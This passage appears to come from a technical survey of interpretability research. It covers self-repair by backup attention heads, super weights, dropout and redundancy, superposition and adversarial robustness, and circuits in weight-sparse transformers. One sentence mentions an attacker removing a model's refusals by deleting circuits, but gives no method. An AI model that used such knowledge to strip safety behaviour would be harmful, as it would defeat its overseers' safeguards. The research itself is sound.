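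A dormant backup can also produce a straight line. If q in the proof's formula can take values between 0 and 1, as if the primary heads were working at part strength, the backup contributes 1 − q, which is linear in q. This line differs from the Mistral neuron's at the intact end, where a dormant part contributes zero and an opposing part contributes less than zero. Ahmad and colleagues' data include an example of each. Another Mistral neuron has own = 0.095 and γ = −0.093, so averaged over true and false statements it contributes 0.002 in the intact model and 0.095 once the core's information is gone. This neuron counts as a counterweight under the law, but it behaves like a dormant backup.

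Gong and colleagues ran a similar test on the real backups by weakening the primary heads in steps of 25%. The average damage from removing a backup rose from 0.047 with the primary heads intact to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104. The rise is almost perfectly linear, so the backups show no sign of switching on at a threshold, although an average over eight heads could hide thresholds in single ones. The damage is above zero even in the intact model, so on average the backups already help a little there, rather than being dormant or reducing support for the right answer.

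Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured both kinds of repair on the same task in six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. They removed heads that retrieve the right name until the direct contribution had fallen by about 0.8. They then divided the recovery into three parts: weaker suppression by two *copy-suppression* heads, the response of all other heads and MLP blocks, and the rescaling by LayerNorm. Copy-suppression heads lower a name's score after earlier heads have raised it.

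| Parameters | Direct contribution removed | Recovery from weaker suppression | Recovery from other heads and MLP blocks | Recovery from rescaling | Remaining fall in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

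(A negative number in the last column means that the margin ended up higher than before the damage.)

The smallest model recovered mainly because suppression weakened. In the one-billion-parameter model, suppression did not weaken, and the recovery came from other heads, with one head contributing most of the positive response. This is strong evidence against a single explanation of recovery, even for one task in one model family.

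Gupta and colleagues also blocked the retrieval heads' output from reaching selected later heads, while the rest of the network still received it. The backups hardly responded to this, although they had responded when the retrieval heads were removed entirely. They must therefore respond mostly to changes in other parts of the network, whereas the copy-suppression heads did respond to the direct loss. The simplest version of the opposition account, in which a later part receives the damaged part's output and counteracts it in proportion, fits copy suppression much better than it fits the backups.

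### Is it insurance?

If backups are dormant, the network uses some of its capacity for parts that contribute little until something fails, like the check units in the ten-behaviour example. If repair comes from weaker opposition, the network sets aside no capacity for it, because the opposing parts already serve a function in the intact model and the robustness is a by-product.

Gupta and colleagues hypothesize that suppression exists to correct an overshoot. In the four smaller Pythia models, the right name's lead over the wrong one was larger in the middle layers than at the end. Suppression reduced the lead by about 1.1 in the smallest model, but by only 0.2 in the largest, which had no overshoot. Overshoot and suppression also tended to develop together during training, but nobody has tested whether changing one changes the other.

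Several results suggest that models devote little capacity purely to backup on this task. Removing all eight backup heads from an otherwise intact GPT-2 lowered its margin by 0.30, so these heads contribute even when the primary heads are working. Removing the primary and backup heads together also changed the model's predictions on unrelated text, which suggests that some of these heads have other functions. Larger models, which have more capacity to spare, repaired less of the damage. The three smallest Pythia models recovered fully, while the two largest recovered about a third of the loss. The large models still had protective responses. Preventing the most responsive heads in the 12-billion-parameter model from reacting lowered its margin by a further 0.30.

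To separate the accounts, an experiment could weaken the primary heads in small steps and measure each backup head's contribution separately, with LayerNorm's scaling held fixed. A contribution that stays flat and then rises would indicate that the backup switches on. A steady rise from zero would indicate that the backup was dormant and responds gradually, while a steady rise from below zero would indicate that it was already opposing the primary heads.

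The experiment should weaken the primary heads in two ways, by moving their outputs towards zero and towards their outputs for the sentence with the names exchanged, because the choice may affect whether a backup head responds. Gong and colleagues use head 6 in layer 10 of GPT-2 as their example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they zeroed the three primary heads. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable response from the same head when they replaced the outputs of two of the primary heads with those from the exchanged sentence. The third is in the same layer as head 6 and cannot affect it, so the disagreement must come from the different interventions or the different ways of measuring a contribution. Head 6 may respond to something that the primary heads output for both sentences, so that swapping their outputs leaves it in place.

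Even a clear result would not settle whether the backups are insurance, since a head that is inactive on these sentences could be active on others. Testing that would require removing only the backups from the intact model and measuring how much performance drops on a broad sample of text. If the backups are insurance, performance should hardly drop on any of it.

### Whole layers and single weights

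The Hydra effect concerned whole layers, and opposition can explain compensation at that scale too. Ahmad and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Patrawala and others, which found that layers reduce the effect of the layers next to them. Suppose one layer adds 1.0 to a margin and the next layer subtracts 0.2 in response. Deleting the first layer also removes the subtraction, so the margin falls by 0.8 instead of 1.0. This would look like 20% self-repair, although neither layer is a spare.

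Both kinds of compensation depend on the survival of the parts that do the repairing. Gupta and colleagues zeroed half of the attention heads in each Pythia model, exempting only the copy-suppression heads from selection. The average repair was around zero when they chose the heads at random. Some repair remained, though less in larger models, when they included as many of the top retrieval heads as possible. The choice also matters when whole layers are deleted, as it did in the small hybrid language model.

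At the other extreme, some models collapse after losing very few weights. Yu and colleagues identified such *super weights*, which produce extremely large activations. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed them in five models, and all five became far worse at predicting text. Perplexity rose 3,663-fold in OLMo-1B and about 4,400-fold in OLMo-7B. On a multiple-choice science test, OLMo-7B's accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, but OLMo-1B's fell almost to chance.

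The same weights seem to matter whatever the text is about. The same nine weights in OLMo-1B produced the largest activation spikes in each of 1,000 random passages. But a weight's size alone does not show whether it matters in this way. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the largest weights in five further models and saw no measurable effect. Those models may still have super weights that this method missed.

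Super weights are hard to reconcile with the view that training creates backups where they are most useful. Backing up these few weights would take almost no capacity and would prevent a total collapse if they were removed, yet the models have no working backup for them. This makes sense if training only rewards good predictions from an undamaged network. Self-repair would then occur wherever the intact network happens to contain overlapping or opposing parts, regardless of how much damage losing a part would do.

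### Explanations that hold only for the intact model

A circuit explanation is *faithful* if the circuit's parts reproduce the behaviour when everything else is replaced by average values. It is *complete* if the circuit also responds to damage as the full model does. Experimenters test this by removing the same heads from both and comparing how much the margin drops in each.

A circuit explanation can pass a faithfulness test but fail a completeness test. A circuit that contains the primary name movers but not the backups can describe how GPT-2 normally picks "Mary", but it does not predict how little changes when the name movers are removed. In Gong and colleagues' test, the drop in such a circuit differed from the drop in the full model by 0.47. Adding the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest reduced this gap to 0.24, while adding eight random heads resulted in a gap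 of 0.50.

A small gap does not prove that the added heads are the right ones. Adding eight heads chosen only for having the largest effects after the damage reduced the gap even further, to 0.18. But only one of them was a known backup, and removing them changed the model's predictions differently from removing the known backups.

Leaving out the backups matters little if the explanation is meant to show how the intact model picks a name. It matters more to someone who wants to remove an ability, or to an attacker who wants to remove a model's refusals, because they could delete every part of a faithful circuit and find the behaviour almost unchanged. Self-repair can also prevent double dissociation tests from detecting modules, as the spare copies did in the 30-unit layout.

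Conditional co-ablation can find the next set of parts, but only if researchers already know the primary ones, and the search may need several rounds. With all eleven name movers removed, GPT-2's average margin for "Mary" over "John" is still 1.27, which makes "Mary" three to four times as likely.

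## Whether protection against loss uses up capacity

GPT-2's backup heads may use little extra capacity, since they also help when the model is intact. The capacity that protection uses is clearer in networks that had to learn it. *Dropout* silences a random share of a layer's neurons at every training step, so the network has to work with the rest.

### Why dropout spreads features out

Suppose the feature "open quotation" is present with strength 1, and dropout silences each neuron with probability ½. The usual version of dropout doubles the surviving neurons' outputs to keep the average the same. If a single neuron carries the feature, the reading is equally likely to be 0 or 2, so the average squared error is 1. If four neurons carry it and the readout averages them, the error falls to ¼, and with sixteen neurons it falls to 1/16. In general, with k neurons and a dropout probability of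 p, the error is p/(k(1 − p)). Training reduces errors, so it favours spreading a feature over many neurons.

When several features are spread across the same neurons, dropout can create interference between features that were perfectly separate. In the mixed four-neuron layer, "open quotation" had the direction (½, ½, ½, ½) and "plural subject" had (½, −½, ½, −½), and neither affected the other's reading. If neuron 1 is dropped on an input that contains only an open quotation, the reading for "plural subject" moves from 0 to −0.25 (before any rescaling). Each additional feature adds another reading that dropout can disturb, so a network can limit the interference by representing fewer features.

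Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, calculated how much capacity a network uses to protect against dropout in an ideal case. Let C be the amount of information that a layer can carry without dropout, and let dropout erase a share D of the neurons in each of N layers. If the network's code has no redundancy, every layer loses a share D of the remaining information, and only C(1 − D)ᴺ gets through. A network that corrects the errors at each layer can carry C(1 − D) through all N layers. With 20% dropout and ten layers, 80% of C gets through with error correction and 11% without it, but the network that corrects errors must give up a fifth of its capacity from the start.

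Protection takes up little capacity here because the calculation assumes a very efficient code, more like the shared checks of the 12-unit layout than like separate copies. Training may not produce such a code. Marshall and Kirchner trained a very deep network to preserve its input under dropout, and they estimated that information about the input no longer decayed exponentially from layer to layer. Networks can therefore learn some form of error correction, though the result doesn't show how efficient it is.

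### Reading redundancy from a layer's activity

Marshall and Kirchner looked for redundancy in trained networks using the covariance matrix of a layer's activations, which records how much each neuron varies and how much each pair varies together. The eigenvalues of this matrix are the variances of the layer's activity along a set of perpendicular directions. Two independent neurons, each with a variance of 1, give eigenvalues of 1 and 1. If the second neuron is a copy of the first, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. Eigenvalues that fall off steeply therefore mean the layer uses few of its available directions.

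In many networks, the n-th eigenvalue is roughly proportional to nᵅ, where α is negative. With α = −1, the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first, and with α = −2 it is a hundredth. Marshall and Kirchner trained networks to compress and reconstruct images, and found that more dropout generally made the eigenvalues fall more steeply. In the later layers of a network with high dropout, the eigenvalues also began to form a step, a group of large values followed by a sharp drop, as they would in an error-correcting code. The step was less sharp than in a textbook code, and Marshall and Kirchner did not identify which code the network had learned. In the language model GPT-2 XL, α stayed above −1 in every layer, which suggests less redundancy.

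A steep fall in the eigenvalues shows that a layer has unused directions, but not that the network would still work after losing neurons. The covariance matrix of four identical neurons, each with a variance of 1, has eigenvalues of 4, 0, 0 and 0. A layer in which one neuron has a variance of 4 and the other three never change has the same eigenvalues, because the two layers differ only by a rotation, but it loses its whole signal if the active neuron fails. Networks trained with dropout are more likely to spread a feature across several neurons, because a feature on a single neuron would cause large errors whenever that neuron was dropped during training.

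*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2021) shows with a simple construction that even exact copies of a neuron may fail to protect a network. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation u, and a later neuron needs to receive exactly u. The weights from the two copies could be 50.5 and −49.5, which sum to 1. If the second copy fails, the later neuron receives 50.5u. The paper calls a neuron *redundant* if its activity is a linear combination of the activity of others, and *prunable* if the network can lose it without a significant change in output. These two copies are redundant but not prunable.

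The distinction also matters in trained networks. Casper and colleagues trained AlexNet image classifiers of several widths, without dropout or similar methods. When the random starting weights had low variance, wide networks withstood random ablation much better than narrow ones. When the variance was higher, wider networks developed many more correlated neurons but gained much less protection against ablation.

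### Spare neurons in wide layers

Wide networks can become robust to losing neurons without being trained for it. Casper and colleagues varied the width of image classifiers from a quarter of the standard width to four times the standard. They removed neurons at random to estimate how many a network could lose before a fifth of its answers changed. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, each doubling of the width multiplied this number by 3.2 to 3.9 on average. The number of neurons the networks could not spare also grew, but more slowly.

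Vedant Nanda, Speicher and colleagues found that much of the information in a wide layer is available from almost any large enough group of its neurons (*Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, 2023). (This is not the Nanda of the 2024 self-repair study.) They took image classifiers trained on ImageNet, picked a random subset of neurons from the last layer before the output, and trained a new linear classifier on just those neurons. In ResNet50, a classifier using a random 20% of the 2,048 neurons came within 5% of the whole layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, and the choice of neurons made little difference.

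The table gives the share of neurons they could discard at random and still reach 90% of the whole layer's accuracy.

| Network | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Pets (37 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 95% | 80% | 80% |

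The same ResNet50 layer looks highly redundant for sorting pets but much less so for sorting flowers, so neurons that are spare for one task may be necessary for another. Redundancy also depends on the layer's width. When Nanda and colleagues retrained ResNet50 with fewer and fewer neurons in this layer, the redundancy gradually disappeared, and with only eight neurons they needed about 90% of them. As they discarded more neurons, accuracy fell mainly on a few classes, so a small drop in average accuracy can hide a large drop for some kinds of image.

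These experiments trained a new classifier on each subset of neurons, so they do not show that the original network would keep working after losing 80% of a layer. Its output weights would not be refitted to the remaining neurons, and they could depend on cancellations like the one between 50.5 and −49.5. Casper and colleagues' random ablations are better evidence of robustness because they left the rest of the network unchanged.

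Dropout had little effect on redundancy in two studies. Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet50 with dropout rates from 10% to 80% and found almost the same redundancy in all of the networks. Casper and colleagues found that dropout only modestly affected how the number of prunable and redundant neurons grew with width. These results seem to conflict with the steeper eigenvalue spectra that Marshall and Kirchner found, but the networks and measures differ. A wide classifier may already be so redundant that dropout adds little.

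If this redundancy comes from slack, it takes up little useful capacity, because the neurons would otherwise be unused. It should then shrink when a network of the same size has more to learn. A model trained on more data per parameter should therefore lose more accuracy from *pruning*, which deletes weights or neurons to save space, and from *quantisation*, which stores each weight with fewer digits. Casper and colleagues provide indirect evidence from image classifiers trained on random labels, which a network can only memorise. The number of spare neurons still grew quickly with width in most cases, but in one type of network (ResNet56) the number of prunable neurons slightly less than doubled with each doubling of the width. Heavier demands may therefore reduce a network's slack without removing it, although the experiment changed the labels and not the amount of data.

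### Counting effective features

If protection takes up capacity that a network could otherwise use, networks with more protection should represent fewer features. Testing this requires counting a network's features, which nobody knows in advance. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) counts them using a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a list that is usually much longer than the number of neurons. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total strength of the directions it uses.

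Bereska and colleagues treat each direction as a feature and calculate its share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs. The number of *effective features* is

F = eᴴ, where H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

H is the entropy of the shares, a standard measure of how evenly they are distributed. If four features have equal shares of 25%, H is ln 4 and F is exactly 4. If the shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, H is 0.94 and F is about 2.6, because the three weaker features count for less. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. For a layer of two neurons, this measure is 2 in the first example and 1.3 in the second.

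The measure works well where researchers can check it. In 100 toy models like those of Elhage and colleagues, it correlated at 0.94 with values calculated directly from the models' weights. In other networks, the count depends on the settings of the sparse autoencoder. If the penalty is too weak, the autoencoder keeps splitting features into smaller ones as its list of directions gets longer. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare networks under the same settings, not as a literal count.

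They applied it to small networks of four widths, from 16 to 128 neurons, with dropout rates from 0% to 90%. The networks learned three tasks, each of which was to tell whether four bits contain an odd number of ones. More dropout consistently reduced the number of effective features, by up to 50%, and the reduction was sharper in narrow networks than in wide ones.

This pattern would appear if protection against loss used up capacity. A wide layer can spread each feature over several neurons and still represent every feature, but a narrow layer has to drop some. The result is also compatible with Marshall and Kirchner's claim that dropout discourages neurons with a single meaning. Dropout could push networks towards something like the mixed four-neuron layer, whose neurons are polysemantic without any superposition.

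But the experiment doesn't prove that protection displaced the missing features. Accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so the networks may have had fewer features because they learned the tasks less well. At 90% dropout, a layer of 16 neurons has an average of 1.6 working neurons during training. F can also fall without any feature disappearing, for example when four equal shares become 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. Bereska and colleagues also did not ablate neurons to check whether the networks with fewer features were better protected. A stronger test would compare networks with equal accuracy, count their features and then measure how many neurons each can lose.

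### Typical inputs and chosen inputs

Robustness to hostile inputs may also require extra capacity. In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated how much wider a layer has to be to withstand an opponent who chooses the input. In their model, a layer of width d represents m features in random directions, with k present at a time. For every pair of features, an output has to indicate whether both are present.

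The width must grow in proportion to k log m, when m is much larger than k, for the outputs to almost certainly all be correct on a random input. It must grow in proportion to k² log m for them to be correct on every possible input, the same rate that Garg and colleagues found sufficient for accurate linear readouts.

The difference arises because interference partly cancels on a typical input. The overlaps of k random features with a given readout add up to about √(k/d), so d has to grow in proportion to k to keep the total below a fixed limit. Someone who knows the directions can pick k features whose overlaps with the readout all have the same sign. The total then grows in proportion to k, so d has to grow in proportion to k².

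A layer can have high average accuracy and still make errors on most inputs. In one of Li and colleagues' simulations, a layer represented about a trillion features, with 1,024 present at a time. On average, only about one output in 10²¹ was wrong, but there were so many outputs that 85% of random inputs still produced at least one error. A deliberately chosen input could produce more.

These results hold for a single layer with random directions, and the k² result also assumes a fixed threshold for every output. A trained network might have a better arrangement of features. The attacker here also chooses which features are present, whereas in most research on adversarial inputs the attacker makes a small change to an ordinary input, such as slightly altering every pixel of a photograph.

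### Does superposition make networks easier to attack?

An attacker can also exploit interference with small changes. Suppose a feature's readout overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 other features. Nudging each of those features by 0.05 in the direction that raises the readout adds only 0.005 per feature, but 0.5 in total. On ordinary inputs, few of these features are active and their effects rarely line up, so training on those inputs creates no pressure to remove this weakness.

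Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition is at least one cause of networks' vulnerability to adversarial inputs, and perhaps the main one. They trained toy models to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they increased superposition by making the features rarer, the models became more vulnerable to attack, except for a dip in vulnerability when the features formed pairs with opposite directions.

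They also tested the reverse direction with *adversarial training*, in which a network is trained on inputs that an attack has altered. The resulting models had fewer features per dimension and were harder to attack. Some were more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) examines which features adversarially trained models drop. In one experiment, 30 of the 100 features had values up to 6 and the other 70 had values up to 0.2. The adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. At two of those levels, models with ordinary training kept all 100 features.

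This result is clean partly because of how Elimadi set up the data. An attack could change an input by 10% of its average length, or roughly 1, which is about five times the largest value a weak feature can have. An attack could therefore swamp any weak feature, and dropping weak features added almost nothing to the error on clean inputs. The experiment supports the idea that adversarial training discards features too fragile to defend, but real networks may not have such a sharp division between strong and weak features. Elimadi also limited the tests to the range of sparsity in which adversarially trained models consistently dropped more features.

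The evidence from larger networks is weaker. Gorton and Lewis could not set the amount of superposition in ResNet18, an image classifier, so they compared versions with different amounts of adversarial training. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but a layer may also be easier to reconstruct, whatever its superposition, if its neurons repeat more of one another's information. Nanda and colleagues found more of this repetition in an adversarially trained ResNet50 than in the ordinary version.

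Bereska and colleagues counted effective features directly and found that adversarial training can raise or lower the number. In networks that sorted images into two classes, the count rose to as much as double, while with ten classes it fell by up to 60%. The effect also depended on capacity. Single-layer networks with 8 neurons lost features on every task, while those with 512 neurons gained features even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the count in the late layers rose to as much as four times its original value. When the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width, the late layers no longer gained features.

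Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity becomes more robust by adding features, while a network without it has to drop some. This contradicts the claim that robustness always requires less superposition. It agrees with the dropout results, in which narrow networks also lost the most. Some of their findings do not fit this conclusion. Fully connected networks with two classes occasionally had fewer features than those with three, and with three classes, mild adversarial training often increased the number of features while stronger training reduced it. Bereska and colleagues also changed the training and then measured the features, so their experiments cannot show whether gaining or losing features made the networks more robust.

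## What small, separate circuits cost in compute and capability

Keeping behaviours apart can use up capacity, just as protecting them can. Some of the clearest measurements of this effect come from small language models that OpenAI trained to have very few connections, which Gao, Rajaram and colleagues describe in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). If each neuron can have only a few connections, spreading a concept over many neurons uses connections that the network needs elsewhere, so training should favour small circuits.

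### Training with few connections

Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept started at 100% and shrank during the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every *node* a switch. A node is a neuron, a channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the *residual stream*, the vector that carries information between layers. An *edge* is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. Switching a node off replaces its activation with its average over ordinary code (mean ablation). They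 froze the model's weights and trained the switches to keep as few nodes as possible while reaching a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models (those without the limit on weights) that predicted code equally well. The circuits are sufficient for their tasks because they reach the target loss with every other node switched off. The researchers tested whether the circuits are also necessary by removing only their nodes, which severely harmed performance on the task.

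This is good evidence that the circuits are compact, but weaker evidence that they are modular, because two small circuits can share nodes. The removal test also measured damage only to the target task, so it is not a double dissociation. Gao and colleagues found that only some nodes had a single meaning across all the training data, and that concepts in harder tasks were still spread over nodes that also had other functions.

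### How a model closes a quotation

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP block respond to the token that opens the string. One is positive for both kinds of quotation mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
2. An attention head in a later layer looks for the first neuron's signal and copies the second neuron's signal from the same position to the end of the text. A positive value makes the model close the string with a double mark, and a negative value makes it use a single one.

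The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 may serve other behaviours, so deleting the neurons and channels could disrupt those behaviours too.

In a circuit for closing lists, one attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100, so the model should mistake long nested lists for flat ones. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

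### Nonzero weights, total parameters and compute

"Parameter efficiency" in these models can refer to either the number of nonzero weights or the total number of weights, including zeros. The table shows how both numbers, and the compute required, change when researchers modify a sparse model.

| Change | Nonzero weights | Total parameters | Compute on current hardware | Prediction of code | Circuits |
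|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set more weights to zero | Fewer | Same | About the same | Worse | Smaller |
| Widen the model but keep the number of nonzero weights | Same | More | More | Better | Smaller |

Widening helps in both respects because it gives training more choice about where to put connections. Suppose a matrix connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 neurons and has 40,000 nonzero weights, or 40 per neuron. With 4,000 inputs and 4,000 neurons, the same 40,000 weights come to 10 per neuron, so each neuron is easier to understand. The wider matrix can still do everything the narrow one can, since it can leave the extra neurons unconnected. A sparse network also stores part of what it has learned in the pattern of its connections, and the wider matrix has 16 times as many positions for each weight, so the choice of position carries four more bits of information.

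Smaller circuits require much more compute, though not necessarily more nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run.

Part of the reason is that graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second this way, compared with about 60 trillion on its general-purpose units. Skipping scattered zeros means using the slower units, so it can't save time unless fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that the share had to be below 1%. Their sparsest models are well below that, but their training method could not easily use the faster code for sparse matrices because it has to calculate an update for every weight, including those currently zero, to decide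 which to keep.

They see a lot of room for improvement but doubt that sparse models can ever match the efficiency of dense ones. Even a chip designed for scattered weights would need extra wiring to carry any weight to the right place, which leaves less room for arithmetic. Nobody has yet kept circuits this readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. Longer training improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger.

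### Circuits that misdescribe the model

The 16-fold difference also depends on the search that finds the circuits. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on short stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks, but only some of them did on a third.

But the same search found a circuit for a nonsense task. Drori searched for a circuit that would predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, in sentences where the model would normally predict "he" or "she". About 30 nodes were enough to give the required word a probability of over 95%, compared with about 10 nodes for the real pronoun task. The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so the search apparently created the circuit by choosing which nodes to switch off.

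Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". In every example used for the search, the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it did not rely on this shortcut. Drori ran the search 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched.

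Drori faults the search, not sparse training. These circuits were also found by replacing switched-off nodes with zeros, while Gao and colleagues used averages. With averages, the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes, which Drori thinks may be a more faithful result. The successful prediction about long lists suggests that at least some of OpenAI's circuits describe what the full model does. But nobody has shown that sparse models keep their 16-fold advantage under a stricter search.

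### What single weights do

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided this problem by studying one weight at a time, without choosing a task first. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), they removed a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those places. A rule counted as good if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

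One weight in OpenAI's sparse model affected performance according to the rule "the current word is *import* or *from*". Restoring the removed weight only at those words recovered all of the lost performance, and restoring it only elsewhere recovered none. This resembles half of a double dissociation.

The researchers tested each rule on ten new samples of text. Reliable rules existed for 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in Drori's, compared with 1.5% in Drori's dense model of the same architecture and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, another dense model. Single weights are therefore much easier to interpret in sparse models, though most nonzero weights still had no reliable rule. Some of these weights may have a clear function that the rules could not express, since almost all the rules used only a few neighbouring words. The rules describe when a weight matters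 but not what it computes.

Even a neuron with a simple label can have separable parts. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The method found different rules for these weights, including separate rules for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

### Whether small circuits are fragile

If deleting a few nodes stops a network from performing a task, its performance on that task is fragile against anyone who knows which nodes to delete. This fragility is a likely side effect of sparse training, which discourages a network from using more neurons for a concept than it needs. It also fits the general pattern Barez and colleagues describe, in which circuits are rarely small, sufficient and necessary all at once, partly because many behaviours have redundant pathways. A circuit that meets all three conditions probably has few backup pathways.

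Under random damage, a sparse model might fail less often than a dense one, but more completely when it does fail. If someone deletes 1% of a model's nodes at random, a circuit of 12 nodes has an 11% chance of losing at least one. A circuit of 192 nodes, 16 times as large, has an 85% chance, but each loss may do less harm.

No published study seems to compare how well sparse and dense models of equal ability survive the same deletions. The removal test that Gao and colleagues describe covers only sparse models. The closest evidence comes from Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim. Removing a single weight changed the loss by 0.0001 or more fairly often in the sparse models, rarely in Drori's dense model, and never among the weights they sampled in Pythia-70m. But Drori's sparse model has only about 2% of its weights left, so the dense version spreads its computation over roughly 50 times as many.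 Removing one weight should therefore have a larger effect in the sparse model even if both models were equally robust to losing the same share of their weights.

Some results suggest that sparse models are not always fragile. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's approach to train a version of GPT-2 that kept about a third of its weights. On two of four tasks, removing the circuit they found did almost no harm or even helped. The model may have had other ways to do these tasks, as GPT-2 does with its backup heads, or the search may have picked the wrong nodes. Drori found that the nodes whose removal did the most damage were often missing from the circuits, although many of these nodes may only keep activity within its normal range.

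OpenAI's list-closing model also contains some redundancy, since attention heads in two successive layers write almost the same signal to one channel. Deleting the second layer's signal raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.004 per token, while replacing it with a rescaled copy of the first layer's signal raised the loss by only 0.0007. The second signal is redundant in Casper and colleagues' sense, because it can be predicted from the first, but the model still performs worse without it.

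### Cheaper ways to get small circuits

Analysing a dense model as it is takes the least compute. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of MLP neurons in ordinary language models are as sparse as those made of sparse autoencoder features. The model may therefore not need special training if the only goal is a readable circuit. Deleting weights from a trained model also takes little compute, but according to *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), it made a vision transformer's weights more modular without making its computation more modular.

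Gao and colleagues tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with *bridges*, which translate activations between it and an existing dense model at every layer. In the sparse model, one channel encoded whether a string had opened with a single or double quote. They changed this channel to indicate a single quote, translated the change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote, so the sparse channel corresponded to a direction in the dense model that affected the same behaviour. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Bridges still require training a sparse model, so Gao and colleagues suggest limiting them to narrow but important behaviours, such as refusal or deception.

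Yan and colleagues make a trained dense model sparse by replacing each weight matrix W with a product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB. Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, and researchers can remove it separately. After replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, they retrained the nonzero values. The result predicted text as well as a sparse model they had trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, with a loss of 3.44 compared with 3.45. Retraining took 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for the from-scratch model, not counting GPT-2's original training. On two tasks, the retrained model's circuits were about as compact as the from-scratch model's. On the other two, removing its circuits had a clear effect, while removing the from-scratch model's circuits did not. But both models kept about a third of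 their weights, so the comparison doesn't show that the method works when only 1 in 1,000 weights is kept.

Training can also shrink the circuit for one chosen behaviour. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), Senthil Kumar repeatedly cuts the least important connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, then trains a small set of added weights so that the remaining connections reproduce the original model's output. The method keeps a cut only if accuracy falls by at most five percentage points and perplexity on other text rises by at most 5%. Across four behaviours and eight models with up to four billion parameters, the circuits were smaller than those from the best standard search in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. For the indirect-object task, the circuit had 24 heads, compared with 61 for an equally accurate circuit in the unmodified model.

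This method keeps most of the model's general ability, but each behaviour needs its own training run, and each MLP block counts as a single component, however complex. The training also requires only that the small circuit be sufficient for the behaviour. It doesn't penalise other routes to the same answer in the full model, so a condensed behaviour may still be hard to delete.

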